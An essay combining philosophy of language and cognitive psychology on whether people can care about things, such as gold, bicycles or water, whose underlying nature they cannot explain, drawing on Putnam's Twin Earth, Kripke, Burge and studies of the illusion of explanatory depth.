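# Can people meaningfully care about things they understand only by their everyday behavior?

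## What it means to care about something you cannot explain

A person can want a gold ring without being able to say what gold is. She may know that gold is yellow, heavy and expensive, that it does not tarnish and that jewelers sell it, but not what makes a metal gold, which is that each of its atoms has 79 protons. People wore gold for thousands of years before anyone knew this. Even without knowing it, she would be upset to learn that her ring was gilded brass. The philosopher Hilary Putnam treated this as ordinary in *The Meaning of "Meaning"* (1975), noting that most people want their gold wedding ring to be real gold and do not need to know how to check.

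People cannot explain much of what they care about. They love their friends without knowing how a brain works, and they campaign for forests without knowing what goes on in the soil. They also tend to overestimate how well they can explain the way things work, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. The question is whether such caring has a definite object and, if so, what that object is.

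The *functional role* of a thing consists of its observable behavior, its uses and its effects on other things. Gold's role includes its color, weight and price, and how easily a goldsmith can hammer it. The *underlying nature* of a thing is what it is made of or how it is built inside, whether or not anyone knows it.

John Locke made nearly the same distinction in 1689, and gold was one of his examples too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence*, his "real essence" is the hidden constitution that causes a thing's observable qualities. His "nominal essence" is the idea people form from those qualities, which for gold is a yellowish, heavy, malleable metal that dissolves in the acid mixture called aqua regia. Locke thought the word "gold" stands for this idea, because a word needs an idea to have meaning and nobody has any idea of the hidden constitution.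 On this view, anything with those qualities is gold, so a buyer who agreed with Locke would accept a substitute that had them all, whereas Putnam's ring wearers would plainly object to it.

An *ontology*, or world model, is the set of kinds of things that a person or machine uses to describe and predict the world. The ring buyer's ontology includes metals and jewelers, while a chemist's includes elements and isotopes. An *ontology shift* is a change to a new set of kinds, in which the old ones may be redefined or missing. Learning some chemistry at school is a mild shift, because "gold" survives with a new definition. Losing one's faith is a severe shift, which an entry on the discussion site LessWrong describes as the clearest human example of an "ontological crisis," in which goals that grew out of the old view become obsolete or even nonsensical and the former believer has to rebuild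 a set of preferences. The *referent* of a word, concept or desire is the thing in the world that it is about.

### Three questions inside "meaningfully"

To ask whether people can *meaningfully* care about what they cannot explain is to ask at least three things:

1. Does the desire have definite conditions under which it is satisfied?
2. Can those conditions outrun what the person knows?
3. Does the desire still guide choice after the person's picture of the world changes?

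The answers need not match. A desire could be perfectly definite today and useless tomorrow, once its owner has learned some physics.

Philosophers usually start from the rule, stated in *Desire's Own Reasons*, that a desire for something is satisfied if and only if that thing obtains. Someone can therefore feel satisfied without getting what she wanted, as when she wants a gold ring and is content until she dies with one made of gilded brass.

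The rule is simple, but spelling out what "that thing" covers is hard. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a woman named Nora who wants tea. There seems to be a fact about whether she wants to own a cup or drink one, and whether she wants it soon or just someday (presumably she wants to drink one soon), even if she has never spelled it out. But she would also protest if the tea turned out to be stale, laced with arsenic, or brought by a robber, and nobody could list every such exception in advance. Nora has no such list, but she knows what to think of arsenic when she hears about it. A person's desire can be definite, in that she can judge each case as it comes up, even if she can't state the rule behind her judgments.

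Friedrich Waismann, a philosopher of the Vienna Circle, gave a deeper reason for doubt. In 1945 he argued that empirical concepts, such as gold, have "open texture", meaning that however carefully people define them, an unforeseen situation may force a revision. Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, stresses that Waismann did not mean vagueness, which more accurate rules can remedy, unlike open texture. If Waismann was right, nobody's desire for gold determines in every possible case what would satisfy it. This is as true of the chemist as of the bride, so open texture is no special objection to caring about something without understanding it. It is a reason to require less of a "definite" desire. A desire is definite enough to be worth arguing about if it rules out brass and settles the other cases its owner is likely to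 meet, even if nobody could say whether some bizarre substance would satisfy it.

Philosophers have long disputed whether the conditions can depend on more than the person knows. *Semantic externalism* is the view that what a word or thought is about depends partly on the speaker's surroundings and community, not only on what the speaker knows. The most famous argument for it is Putnam's, which imagines a planet just like Earth except for the makeup of its water. Internalists hold that the content of a thought depends only on the thinker's own body and brain. Externalism is the more popular position, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*. On the externalist view, the ring buyer can want real gold and leave the testing to people who know how.

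However, critics of this view, including Gabriel Segal, discuss a patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis" and conclude that he has his own notion instead of the doctors'. By the same reasoning, a buyer who only half understands the word "gold" may want whatever fits her partial understanding.

Guiding choice over time has more to do with caring than with wanting. Harry Frankfurt, the philosopher who did most to separate the two, held that a desire can exist for a moment and has "no inherent persistence" (quoted in Rousse 2016, *Care, Death, and Time in Heidegger and Frankfurt*). Caring about something means guiding oneself by it, which requires a future. Frankfurt's later book, *The Reasons of Love*, adds that people who care about a thing are committed to their desire for it and want that desire to last, as a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews explains. So nothing has gone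 wrong if someone's passing fancy for a gold ring ends when they read a chemistry book, but if a widow's attachment to her wedding ring ended that way, most people would wonder whether she had cared about it.

The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska describes caring about someone as a combination that includes acting for that person's welfare for its own sake, paying attention to how they are doing, fearing for them when they are in danger and feeling relief when the danger passes. None of this seems to require an explanation of how the person works, and parents did all of it before biology existed. Caring does require some way to identify the person and tell how they are, and an ontology shift can take that away.

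### For its own sake, or as a means

Some ignorance about a thing is harmless because the person wants it only for what it will bring. A speculator who buys gold to resell it has no reason to care about its protons. Another metal that fetched the same price and was as easy to store would serve just as well. This is *instrumental* valuing, or valuing something as a means, whereas *final* valuing is valuing something for its own sake. (Philosophers who write about desire often say "intrinsic" instead of "final".) People can value the same thing in both ways. In one of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's examples, a father wants his child to do well for the child's sake, and also because he would lose sleep otherwise.

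A person can accept a substitute without having valued the original as a means. Someone may love the color of gold for its own sake and be delighted by any metal that has it. She values part of gold's functional role as an end. Whether a person values something for itself is a separate question from whether she values its role or its nature, and an experiment that records only who accepts the substitute will not distinguish the two.

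Some desires are also neither quite final nor quite instrumental. A granddaughter may want to wear her grandmother's ring to honor her. Wearing it is a way of honoring her, not a step toward honoring her later. Philosophers call this a realizer desire. A physically identical ring from a shop would not satisfy it, because that ring never belonged to her grandmother.

### Two readings of "she wants gold"

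The sentence "she wants gold" is ambiguous, and the ambiguity accounts for a good deal of the disagreement. W. V. Quine set out the general pattern in 1956 with the sentence "I want a sloop" (a sloop is a sailing boat with one mast). Perhaps there is a certain sloop that the speaker has his eye on. Or perhaps any would do, and he is after "mere relief from slooplessness". Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, called these the relational and the notional sense, and he first wrote them out roughly like this:

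- Relational: there is an *x* such that *x* is a sloop and I wish that I have *x*.
- Notional: I wish that there is an *x* such that *x* is a sloop and I have *x*.

The only difference is whether "there is" stands outside the wish or inside it. Philosophers now usually call these desires *de re* and *de dicto*, Latin for "about the thing" and "about what is said". Delia Graff illustrates them with Harry, who wants to meet the mayor of Kenai. If the desire is *de re*, Harry wants to meet a particular person, and would be just as interested in meeting them if they lost an election. If it is *de dicto*, he wants to meet whoever holds the office.

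Gold is a substance, not a single object, so the pattern needs a small adjustment. On the description reading, the buyer wants a ring made of whatever fits her description: yellow, heavy, slow to tarnish, and sold by jewelers as gold. On the other reading, she wants a ring made of the same substance as the rings around her, however wrong her description of it turns out to be. In an honest shop, both readings pick out the same rings. They differ when something else fits the description or when gold stops fitting it.

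However, the description reading does not automatically favor role over nature. "Whatever has the same inner makeup as my mother's ring" is also a description. The ring's actual makeup determines what fits it, and someone who knows no chemistry can easily understand it.

In an example of Quine's, Ralph suspects that a man in a brown hat is a spy. He has also seen a respectable gray-haired man, Bernard Ortcutt, at the beach, and would sincerely deny that Ortcutt is a spy. They are the same man, so Ralph believes he is a spy under one description but not under the other. Quine's remedy was to treat the relational sense of belief as a three-way relation between a believer, an object and an attribute, which holds whatever the object is called. He extended this treatment to wishing. Suppose someone asks the ring buyer whether she wants a ring of element 79. She has never heard of it and says no.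 She may well be right if what she wants depends on how it is described. In the relational sense, though, she has wanted element 79 all along, and a better theory of metals only gives her a new name for it.

### Three test cases

In daily life, a thing's role and its nature usually occur together. Nearly everything that behaves like gold in a jeweler's hands is gold, so we can learn little from ordinary purchases about whether a buyer cares about the role or the nature. Philosophers and psychologists therefore use cases, real or invented, in which one is present without the other.

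In a *duplicate case*, something behaves like the valued thing but has a different makeup or history. Suppose a jeweler copies a woman's wedding ring and swaps the two overnight. The copy looks, weighs and wears the same. It may be a cheaper metal under the surface, or it may be gold of the same quality and differ only in its history, because it was not on her hand at the wedding. She might object to both kinds of copy or to only one, so it matters exactly what an experimenter has changed.

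A *disguise case* is the reverse, where something has the makeup of the valued thing but behaves differently. After a house fire, the woman finds that her ring has melted into a dull lump that still contains all the gold. If she cared about the gold, she still has it, but if she cared about having something to wear on her finger, she has lost that, at least until a goldsmith recasts the lump.

The *missing-thing case* is stranger, because a better theory contains nothing that corresponds to the thing someone values. Suppose a man keeps a chair by the fire for his grandfather's ghost, whose footsteps he thinks he hears at night, and then learns that the sound is pipes cooling. His desire to keep the ghost company refers to nothing and never did, unlike cases where the valued thing is replaced by a copy or changes shape.

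The host's desire may still have had a definite content even if there was no ghost. Quine pointed out that a man can hunt unicorns without hunting griffins, although neither exists. It is less clear what happens to the desire once the host accepts the explanation about the pipes. It may be frustrated for good, or it may lapse. *Desire and Satisfaction*, an article on when desires count as satisfied, discusses Tom, who wants to eat, loses the desire and goes to bed without eating. A rule that counts every unsatisfied desire as frustrated gives the wrong result for Tom, because his desire lapsed. The host's desire may lapse in the same way, or he may find that what he wanted was to remember his grandfather, and keep the chair.

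There are three main views of what people care about in such cases. The first is that they care about what a thing is, so the cheap copy is not an acceptable substitute, while the melted lump keeps some of its value. The second is that they care about what a thing does, so the copy is acceptable and the lump has lost its value. The third is that they care about something defined only within their own world model, so there may be no fact about what it corresponds to in a better model until someone chooses how to translate between the two.

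The question can arise for an AI when it replaces its world model. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) points out that designers may define an AI's goal in terms of the things in its first model, and that the goal may then have no clear meaning in the new one. The paper's example is a machine that has to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. The machine understands temperature as the movement of atoms, then adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not clearly defined objects.

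## How little people know about the things they use and want

Psychologists have studied the illusion of explanatory depth mainly with everyday devices, such as zippers, flush toilets and bicycles, because how a device works is known and researchers can check people's explanations against it.

### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil of Yale University gave the illusion its name in *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science* (2002). Their procedure, which Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, and Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, both retell, goes like this:

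1. Participants learn to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of what shallow, partial and deep understanding of something would look like.
2. They rate how well they understand 48 items, such as a zipper and a can opener.
3. They write a step-by-step account of how four of the items work, giving the causal link between one step and the next, and then rate their understanding of those items again.
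4. They answer a diagnostic question about each item, which they can get right only if they know the mechanism, and rate themselves once more. (In Silk-Eglit and Kurtz's own version, one question was how pulling the handle of an air pump brings air into the chamber.)
5. They read an expert's explanation and, with that in mind, rate how much they had understood before reading it.
6. They rate how well they understand the item now.

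Ratings fell moderately after people tried to explain. Gaviria and Corredor cite a later estimate, based on two of the original studies, of a Cohen's *d* of 0.49. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, so the average rating fell by about half the usual spread among ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average rating after explaining was lower than about 69% of the ratings before.

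Rozenblit and Keil then tried to make the effect go away, according to Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), a blog post that quotes their paper at length. They tested people with less education than the Yale students they had started with, and then younger people. They also warned participants that they would have to explain the items, which made the drop smaller but did not remove it.

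They made the same before-and-after comparison for other kinds of knowledge. According to Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, the illusion was absent for procedures, such as how to cook pasta, and much smaller for facts, such as capital cities, and for stories, such as movie plots. Someone who has forgotten the capital of Australia finds out as soon as she tries to name it, but she can use a zipper for decades without finding out that she can't explain how it works.

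Regression to the mean, which Wilson mentions in *Strength and Persistence of the Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, probably doesn't explain the drop in ratings. Extreme ratings tend to move toward the average when people give them a second time. This could explain the drop if the experimenters had selected the items that people rated highest. But when they choose the items in advance, low ratings should rise about as much as high ones fall, so the average should stay about the same. Regression would also affect ratings of facts and procedures, where the drop was small or absent.

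Meyers and colleagues (2023) found that after people tried to explain one thing, such as how a zipper works, they reported knowing less about unrelated things, such as how snow forms. The experiments were preregistered, meaning that the researchers fixed their hypotheses and analyses before collecting data. Wilson points out that participants gave all their second ratings on a single page, which may have encouraged them to compare the items. But in her own experiment, where people explained six devices and rated twelve, ratings fell even further for the unexplained devices than for the explained ones. In a second experiment, part of the effect remained a week later.

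When someone fails to explain a zipper and then lowers her rating of how well she understands snow, she hasn't discovered a gap in her knowledge of snow. She may have realized how much a proper explanation involves, or she may feel less clever and lower all her ratings. Meyers and colleagues also had a control group copy out an explanation instead of composing one, and that group's ratings also fell, though by less. The ratings are therefore good evidence that people overestimate their knowledge in general, but a poor guide to what a person knows about any particular thing.

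### Bicycles that could not work

In *The science of cycology* (2006), Rebecca Lawson, a psychologist at the University of Liverpool, tested what people know about bicycles as well as what they think they know. She gave people a sketch of an incomplete bicycle and asked them to add the missing parts of the frame, the pedals and the chain. They were then asked to choose the correct position of each part from four pictures, in case their mistakes came only from poor drawing. Lawson counted only mistakes that would have seriously impaired the bicycle. Some people drew a frame that joined the two wheels, which would make steering impossible. The most common error was running the chain around the front wheel as well as the back one, so that it would have to stretch whenever the rider turned.

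| Group | People | At least one drawing error | At least one error in choosing pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-experts, no hint | 81 | 44% | 40% |
| Non-experts told to think about function | 94 | 60% | 55% |
| Cyclists, no hint | 68 | 9% | 13% |

The second group did no better for having a heavy hint. Before they drew anything, Lawson told them to think about what the pedals and chain do and how a rider steers. She attributes most of their higher error rate to the larger share of women in that group, because women in her samples made about three times as many errors as men. (She could not fully explain that difference by experience with bicycles.)

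Unfamiliarity with bicycles doesn't explain the mistakes either, since 97% of the participants who rarely or never cycled had learned to ride. One of them protested, "I know a bike when I see it", but the picture test suggests that many couldn't recognize one at that level of detail. Some people made mistakes even with a real bicycle in front of them during the test.

The non-experts knew something about the mechanism, since they did far better than chance. Someone who guessed at random among four pictures, three times over, would make at least one error 98% of the time. But their idea of the mechanism was incomplete and partly wrong, and they had only a rough sense of how incomplete it was. The first group rated themselves 4.6 out of 7 before the test and 4.5 after it. Those who rated themselves higher made fewer errors, but the correlation was modest.

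Most of the 68 cyclists rode at least weekly, and 31 of them took the test at the annual general meeting of the Merseyside Cycle Campaign. The cyclists knew much more than the other participants, presumably because they had spent more time riding and repairing bicycles. Still, about six of them drew a bicycle that would not have worked properly. It would be strange to conclude that those six did not really care about bicycles.

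Many psychologists hold that a concept is something like a small theory, in which causes explain the features that people can see. Lawson argued that if most people have so little causal knowledge of such a familiar object, that knowledge can hardly be central to their concept of it. Her argument counts against any account in which people think of a thing through a detailed theory of its insides, but not against the more modest idea that people think something inside it matters without knowing the details.

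### Knowing what a thing does and knowing how it works

"How well do you understand how a stapler works?" is an ambiguous question. Zemla and Corral (2024), in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, observe that someone who asks "How does this work?" while trying to connect a phone to a wireless speaker wants instructions, not an explanation of short-range radio waves. They hypothesize that people overrate their understanding partly because they answer the easier question. People know a stapler's functional role, which is what it does and how to use it, and they mistake this for knowledge of its underlying nature, which is how its parts produce the result.

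Zemla and Corral asked 329 students to rate their understanding of 41 devices, including cars, kites and air fryers, on a 7-point scale. Half saw a picture of each whole device, and the other half saw the same kind of device with its parts exposed, such as a car with its hood open or a stapler in six pieces. The average rating was 5.37 for the whole devices and 4.22 for those with exposed parts. The whole device was rated higher in 40 of the 41 cases. The exception was the spray bottle, whose two ratings were almost the same.

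The second experiment used no pictures, because a ballpoint pen in pieces might just look complicated. Students first answered true-or-false questions about either mechanisms or functions, without learning whether their answers were correct. Those asked about mechanisms then rated their understanding of devices lower.

Changing the wording of the original experiment has a similar effect. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz asked 83 students about a zipper and a manual air pump. Some rated their general understanding, as Rozenblit and Keil's participants had, and others rated their understanding of the "physical-mechanical workings". The second instruction made the illusion much smaller overall (*d* = 0.60), shrinking it for the zipper and eliminating it for the pump. The combined analysis seems to count a student's answers about the two devices as separate observations, so the result is less certain than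 the reported statistics imply. But Alter and colleagues had already found much the same when they asked people how well they understood the way a ballpoint pen's parts enable it to work.

The confusion cannot be the whole story, however. Earthquakes and tides have no function in the sense that staplers do, yet Rozenblit and Keil found the illusion there too. It was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance, and they concluded that confusing function with mechanism was a small factor. People also claim to understand a device better when more of its parts are visible, although Zemla and Corral's hypothesis implies that visible parts should remind them of the mechanism they don't know. (Devices that show their parts also tend to have fewer of them, which may account for this.)

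The case of the tides looks less awkward if people are confusing mechanism with behavior in general. Tides have no purpose, but they do have a pattern, and someone who knows that the sea comes in twice a day may feel that she understands why. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* describes the mistake in these broader terms, as assuming that someone who understands something at the level of observation also understands the underlying mechanisms.

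All this suggests that when people know anything about a thing, they mostly know what it does. That gives some support to the view that they care about what it does, because they can hardly be attached to details they have never heard of. The support is limited, though, because Putnam's ring wearers want real gold even if they don't know how to check for it.

### Errors about motion

*Folk physics* is the set of untaught expectations people use to predict how objects move and behave. According to Keil's *The Feasibility of Folk Science* (2010), researchers largely agree that it has roots in infancy. It also contains errors that last into adulthood. In *Intuitive Physics* (1983), the psychologist Michael McCloskey described asking students what happens to a ball that someone drops while walking. The ball keeps the walker's forward speed, so it lands ahead of the point where it left the hand.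 Of the students, 45% knew that it would move forward, 49% thought it would fall straight down, and 6% thought it would move backward.

McCloskey and his colleagues also asked students to draw the path of a ball that comes out of a curved tube lying flat on a table. The ball goes straight once it leaves the tube, because nothing is pushing it sideways, but many students drew it continuing to curve. More than half of the students tested on such problems, including many who had taken physics courses, showed serious misconceptions about motion. McCloskey thought that they believed in something like "impetus", a force inside a moving object that gradually runs out. Medieval philosophers had a similar theory, but there is no such force in Newtonian physics.

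People who get these problems wrong can still catch balls. In 1986 Mary Kaiser and colleagues found that students predicted the path of water from a curved hose better than the path of a ball from a curved tube, although the physics is the same. In *Different Physical Intuitions Exist Between Tasks, Not Domains*, Smith, Battaglia and Vul (2018) found that people drew the path of a ball in free flight wrongly, and in different ways from one another, but that when they had to catch the ball or release it to hit a target, their behavior fitted accurate physics with some allowance for uncertainty. Lawson notes that lifelike displays do not always prevent errors, but how good folk physics looks clearly depends a great deal on how researchers measure it.

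This helps explain why research on everyday physical understanding has reached such mixed conclusions. A 2025 review by Joshua Hartshorne and Mengguo Jing brings together education research, which has documented a great many student errors, and work in developmental psychology and cognitive science, some of which suggests that people's everyday physical judgment is much better than those errors imply. Both findings can be right, because a person can hold a false theory of motion and still anticipate well how things will move. For most purposes, she needs only the ability to anticipate.

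The impetus theory is false, and impetus itself does not exist. But a goalkeeper who believes in it wants to stop the ball, and does not care about stopping the impetus for its own sake. He can identify the ball without his theory. If he later learns Newtonian mechanics, he will stop believing in impetus but still want to stop the ball. A mistaken explanation of a thing does not prevent a person from caring about it, as long as the person does not need the explanation to identify it.

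### Coarse knowledge and other people's knowledge

Keil calls folk theories "a mess". He gives the example of a child who insists that all birds fly, that a penguin is a bird and that penguins cannot fly, and adults contradict themselves too. He argues that people can get by with coarse knowledge despite their ignorance, partly because they know how to use the knowledge of others.

Coarse knowledge of a thing is often enough to use it. Zemla and Corral note that nobody needs a complete understanding of a bicycle to ride it, to notice that a loose chain is why it will not go, or to look up how to fix it. Keil has argued that even fragmentary knowledge may be enough to keep track of what causes what without overloading memory. The illusion of understanding may itself be useful. In a passage that Skeptophilia quotes, Rozenblit and Keil suggest that it "terminates potentially inexhaustible searches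 for ever-deeper understanding", since people who feel they understand enough will stop looking and move on.

For the rest, people rely on experts, and Keil stresses that scientists do too. Most researchers who use brain scanners have only a modest grasp of how the machine turns signals into images. A molecular biologist may depend on specialists in X-ray crystallography, organic chemistry and several other fields, who in turn rely on other specialists. Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), in *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, add that scientists, too, usually think they understand more than they do. One of their examples is Isaac Newton, who in the 1690s correctly calculated which of three dice outcomes was most probable, but whose verbal explanation would have led to wrong answers in slight variants of the problem.

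Relying on experts takes some knowledge of its own. Neuroscientists listen to physicists about scanners and ignore astrologers who talk about the brain, however sincere the astrologers are. Keil reports three studies in which children who knew very little about mechanisms could already sense which areas of expertise were likely to be fruitful. The ring buyer needs a similar ability, because she has to know that a jeweler or a chemist is a better person to ask than a fortune-teller. (Philosophers have built an argument about the meaning of words on this kind of deference.)

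When people rely on what others know, they lose track of whose knowledge it is. Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb described made-up phenomena to participants, who rated their own understanding higher when told that scientists understood the phenomenon and that the explanation was easily accessible, even though they had learned nothing about how it worked. People who overestimate their understanding may also see less need for advice. *Inducing feelings of ignorance makes people more receptive to expert economist opinion*, a 2020 paper by Meyers and colleagues, reports that people who feel ignorant listen to experts more.

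Keil's reply works well where experts exist, but it does less to explain how people could want gold before anyone knew about protons. They could defer to a goldsmith about which samples were gold, but the goldsmith did not know gold's underlying nature either.

### Whether people want things less once they see that they cannot explain them

People may be attached to things partly because they mistakenly think they understand them. If so, they should want those things less when they find out that they don't understand them. The closest tests of this idea concern political policies.

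In *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, Fernbach and colleagues (2013) asked people to explain in detail how certain policies work. Participants then reported understanding the policies less well, and their attitudes became more moderate. Giving reasons for their preferences instead did not have these effects. In a further experiment, people who had explained a policy were less inclined to donate to a group that campaigned on it. These results suggest that when people discover how little they understand a policy, their preferences about it weaken.

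In 2021, however, Jarret Crawford and John Ruscio published three preregistered attempts to replicate the findings, with 306, 405 and 343 participants. People again said that they understood the policies less after trying to explain them, but their positions did not become significantly more moderate. These studies deserve more weight than the experiments they repeated because they were larger and Crawford and Ruscio had committed to their analysis beforehand. Trying to explain a policy seems to make people less confident that they understand it, but it is doubtful that this affects their political attitudes.

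This is more telling than it may seem, because policies are a case in which ignorance ought to matter. Most people support a policy as a means. Someone who favors a cap-and-trade system in order to slow climate change has a good reason to favor it less if she realizes that she can't say how it would reduce emissions. She has no similar reason to care less about a friend whose brain she cannot explain. If supporters of policies mostly keep their positions after such a discovery, there is little ground for expecting friends to drift apart. (A less charitable reading is that people are stubborn about politics, but a stubborn preference does not depend on a feeling of understanding either.)

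Even if the original result had held up, it would not have shown that people cared less about anything they valued for its own sake. A supporter of cap-and-trade may become unsure of the policy and remain just as worried about the climate. A scale from strong opposition to strong support measures her view of the policy, but not how much she cares about the climate.

If caring about a thing required knowing its mechanism, people could care about very little. Four in ten of Lawson's non-experts would be unable to care about a bicycle because they were wrong about the chain. Rozenblit and Keil's participants would be unable to care about zippers, and scientists could care about little, if anything, outside their own specialties. The requirement would be even harder to meet for friends and forests, which are far more complicated than anything in these experiments. It would also mean that nearly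 all parents fail to care about their children, and it is much easier to believe that the requirement is wrong.

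## The view that people care about what a thing is

Semantic externalists argue that people could want gold before anyone knew what it was made of. People had dealt with samples of gold, and on their view both the word "gold" and the desire for it concerned whatever those samples consisted of. If they are right, people can care about a thing's underlying nature before anyone knows what that nature is.

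### Twin Earth

Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, asked readers to imagine Twin Earth, a distant planet almost exactly like ours. The liquid that fills its lakes and falls as rain is XYZ, Putnam's abbreviation for a long and complicated chemical formula, instead of H2O. Some of the people there speak English and call this liquid "water". At normal temperatures and pressures, nobody could tell the two liquids apart.

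Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that "water" means the same on both planets. After analyzing the liquid on Twin Earth, they would report that the word means XYZ there, just as visitors from Twin Earth would report that it means H2O on Earth.

Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, before either planet had developed modern chemistry. Oscar is an ordinary English speaker on Earth, and he has a counterpart on Twin Earth with the same beliefs, feelings and inner monologue. Putnam held that Oscar's word "water" already referred to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, about fifty years before anyone on either planet could have found this out. Since the two men were in the same state of mind, something else had to help determine what they were talking about.

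Putnam gave a rule to explain why "water" referred to the same thing in 1750 as in 1950. Something is water if and only if it is the same liquid as most of the stuff that we have called "water". Two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important physical properties, and finding out whether they do may take any amount of scientific research. Someone who defines the word by pointing to a glass and saying "this is water" assumes that the glass holds a normal sample. If it turns out to hold gin, he withdraws the definition. On this account, chemists worked out the composition of water without changing what the word meant, and their discovery made it possible to show that anyone who had called XYZ "water" in Oscar's language was mistaken.

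The rule also covers possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could have been. There are two versions to choose from:

- A thing in world *W* is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff that people in *W* call "water".
- A thing in world *W* is water if and only if it is the same liquid as the stuff that we call "water" in the actual world.

On the first version, XYZ would be water in any world where it filled the lakes. Putnam chose the second, on which a liquid in any world is water only if it is the same substance as our own samples. He compared "water" to words like "here" and "I", whose referents depend on who is speaking and where.

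In Putnam's other example, Archimedes has a piece of metal, X, that no test of his day could distinguish from gold. Putnam thought that Archimedes would have been wrong to call X gold. If "gold" had meant whatever passed the tests of the time, he would have been right, and X would have stopped being gold when the tests improved. Putnam also thought that Archimedes could have come to see his mistake. X might have separated into two metals when melted, or vaporized at a different temperature from his other samples. If he had watched these experiments, he would have begun to doubt that X was gold, even without a theory to explain them.

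This is better evidence about caring than Twin Earth, because it concerns what a person would say if he knew more. But it depends on a guess about what the ancient Greeks intended, and Putnam admitted he could not be certain of that. The philosopher Jacob McDowell, in *Externalism without Essentialism*, cites an awkward case from the historian G. E. R. Lloyd. Aristotle collected the vapor from heated wine and called the liquid water, just like the liquid he got from seawater. Lloyd thinks it would be anachronistic to call this a mistake, because Aristotle had no notion of a chemically pure substance. An externalist can reply that Aristotle might have changed his mind after a few more experiments, but nobody can check whether he would have.

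### Ignorance and error

Saul Kripke reached a similar view by thinking about people's names in *Naming and Necessity*, a series of lectures from 1970. He argued against the theory that a name refers to whoever fits the description the speaker has in mind, on the grounds that speakers often know too little for this theory to work and that some of what they believe is false. Michael Devitt (2021), in *Reflections on Naming and Necessity*, considers this argument from "ignorance and error" Kripke's most powerful argument against description theories.

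Ignorance is the simpler problem. Many people know only that Richard Feynman was a famous physicist. That description fits dozens of people, yet when they say "Feynman" they are talking about him. For the problem of error, Kripke used the logician Kurt Gödel, whom many people know only as the man who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Suppose that an unknown man named Schmidt had really done the work and Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. On the description theory, those people have been talking about Schmidt all along. It is more natural to say that they were talking about Gödel and believed something false about him. (An admirer of the theorem might decide that she would rather have met Schmidt, since what a name refers to need not be what she values.)

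Kripke suggested instead that someone names a baby and speakers then pass the name along to one another. A person at the end of this chain refers to that baby, however little she knows about him. Kripke extended the idea to substances. Iron pyrite, or fool's gold, has the appearance most people use to recognize gold, but it is not gold. If gold's yellow color turned out to be an optical illusion, people would conclude that gold was not yellow, rather than that gold did not exist.

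People's attachments to one another seem to work this way too. A woman may learn after her father's death that he invented most of his stories about the war. She had false beliefs about him, but he was still the man she loved.

### Relying on people who know

Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His idea of both was roughly that of a common tree that sheds its leaves, but when he said "elm" he was still referring to elms, because other people know the difference. Putnam called this the division of linguistic labor. Some people wear gold rings, others sell them, and a few can tell whether a ring is really gold. Everyone to whom gold matters needs the word, but most of them can rely on those few to test for it.

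Tyler Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, made other people's usage the center of his argument, which has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis for years and knows a good deal about it. He also believes that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but gives up the belief and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
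2. Imagine that the same man had lived the same life, with the same pains and the same words in his ears, in a community whose doctors and dictionaries applied "arthritis" to other rheumatoid ailments as well, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community "arthritis" does not mean arthritis, and the man has had no chance to pick up the notion. So he does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has a different belief, which may well be true.

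Nothing about the man's body or experience differs between the two cases. Burge concluded that what people think depends partly on their community.

Putnam's story of 1750 and Burge's story of the patient support externalism in different ways. Åsa Wikforss, in her critical survey *Semantic Externalism and Psychological Externalism*, points out that expert usage cannot explain why "water" had different referents on the two planets in 1750, because experts on both would have described their liquids in the same way. Only the samples differed in that case, while in Burge's the disease is the same and only the usage differs. A modern ring buyer can rely on both samples and experts, but an ancient buyer had only samples to rely on for gold's underlying nature.

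### From words to desires

So far this is a theory of what people are talking about. To reach a conclusion about what they want, an externalist can argue as follows:

1. "Water" refers to a hidden kind, namely the one that most of our samples belong to.
2. The word keeps that reference inside the sentence "She wants water."
3. Only the thing a person wants can satisfy her desire for it.
4. So facts that she does not know, and that perhaps nobody knows, can satisfy or frustrate her desire.

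Most of the controversy is about the second step. Putnam did not take it in 1975, since he described the two Oscars as being in the same psychological state. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Burge and Colin McGinn soon observed that the point about words also applied to thoughts. In *Externalism and Norms*, Macdonald (1998) reconstructs Burge as arguing that a sincere speaker believes what she says, so if the meaning of her words depends on things outside her, the content of her beliefs and desires does too.

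The argument requires only that H2O would satisfy a woman in 1750 who wanted water and that XYZ would not. She does not have to recognize every name for what she wants, so it doesn't matter that she would have denied wanting H2O, just as the ring buyer denies wanting element 79.

If the argument works, it explains why people reject fool's gold even when they cannot detect it. Suppose a customer buys a nugget that fits everything she knows about gold, and an assayer then reports that it is pyrite. Most customers would want their money back. If she had wanted only something that fit her description of gold, she would already have it, and the report would only be a curiosity. On the externalist account, she learns from the report that she never got what she paid for, and it makes sense that she trusts the assayer over her own eyes.

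The customer's reaction is not conclusive, though, because she may be thinking of the resale value. Fool's gold also shatters under a hammer, while gold flattens, so someone who cared only about what gold does could reject it too. Twin Earth should rule out that explanation, because XYZ does everything water does. But not everyone shares Putnam's verdict, and Tobia, Newman and Knobe find that people use two sets of criteria for kinds like water.

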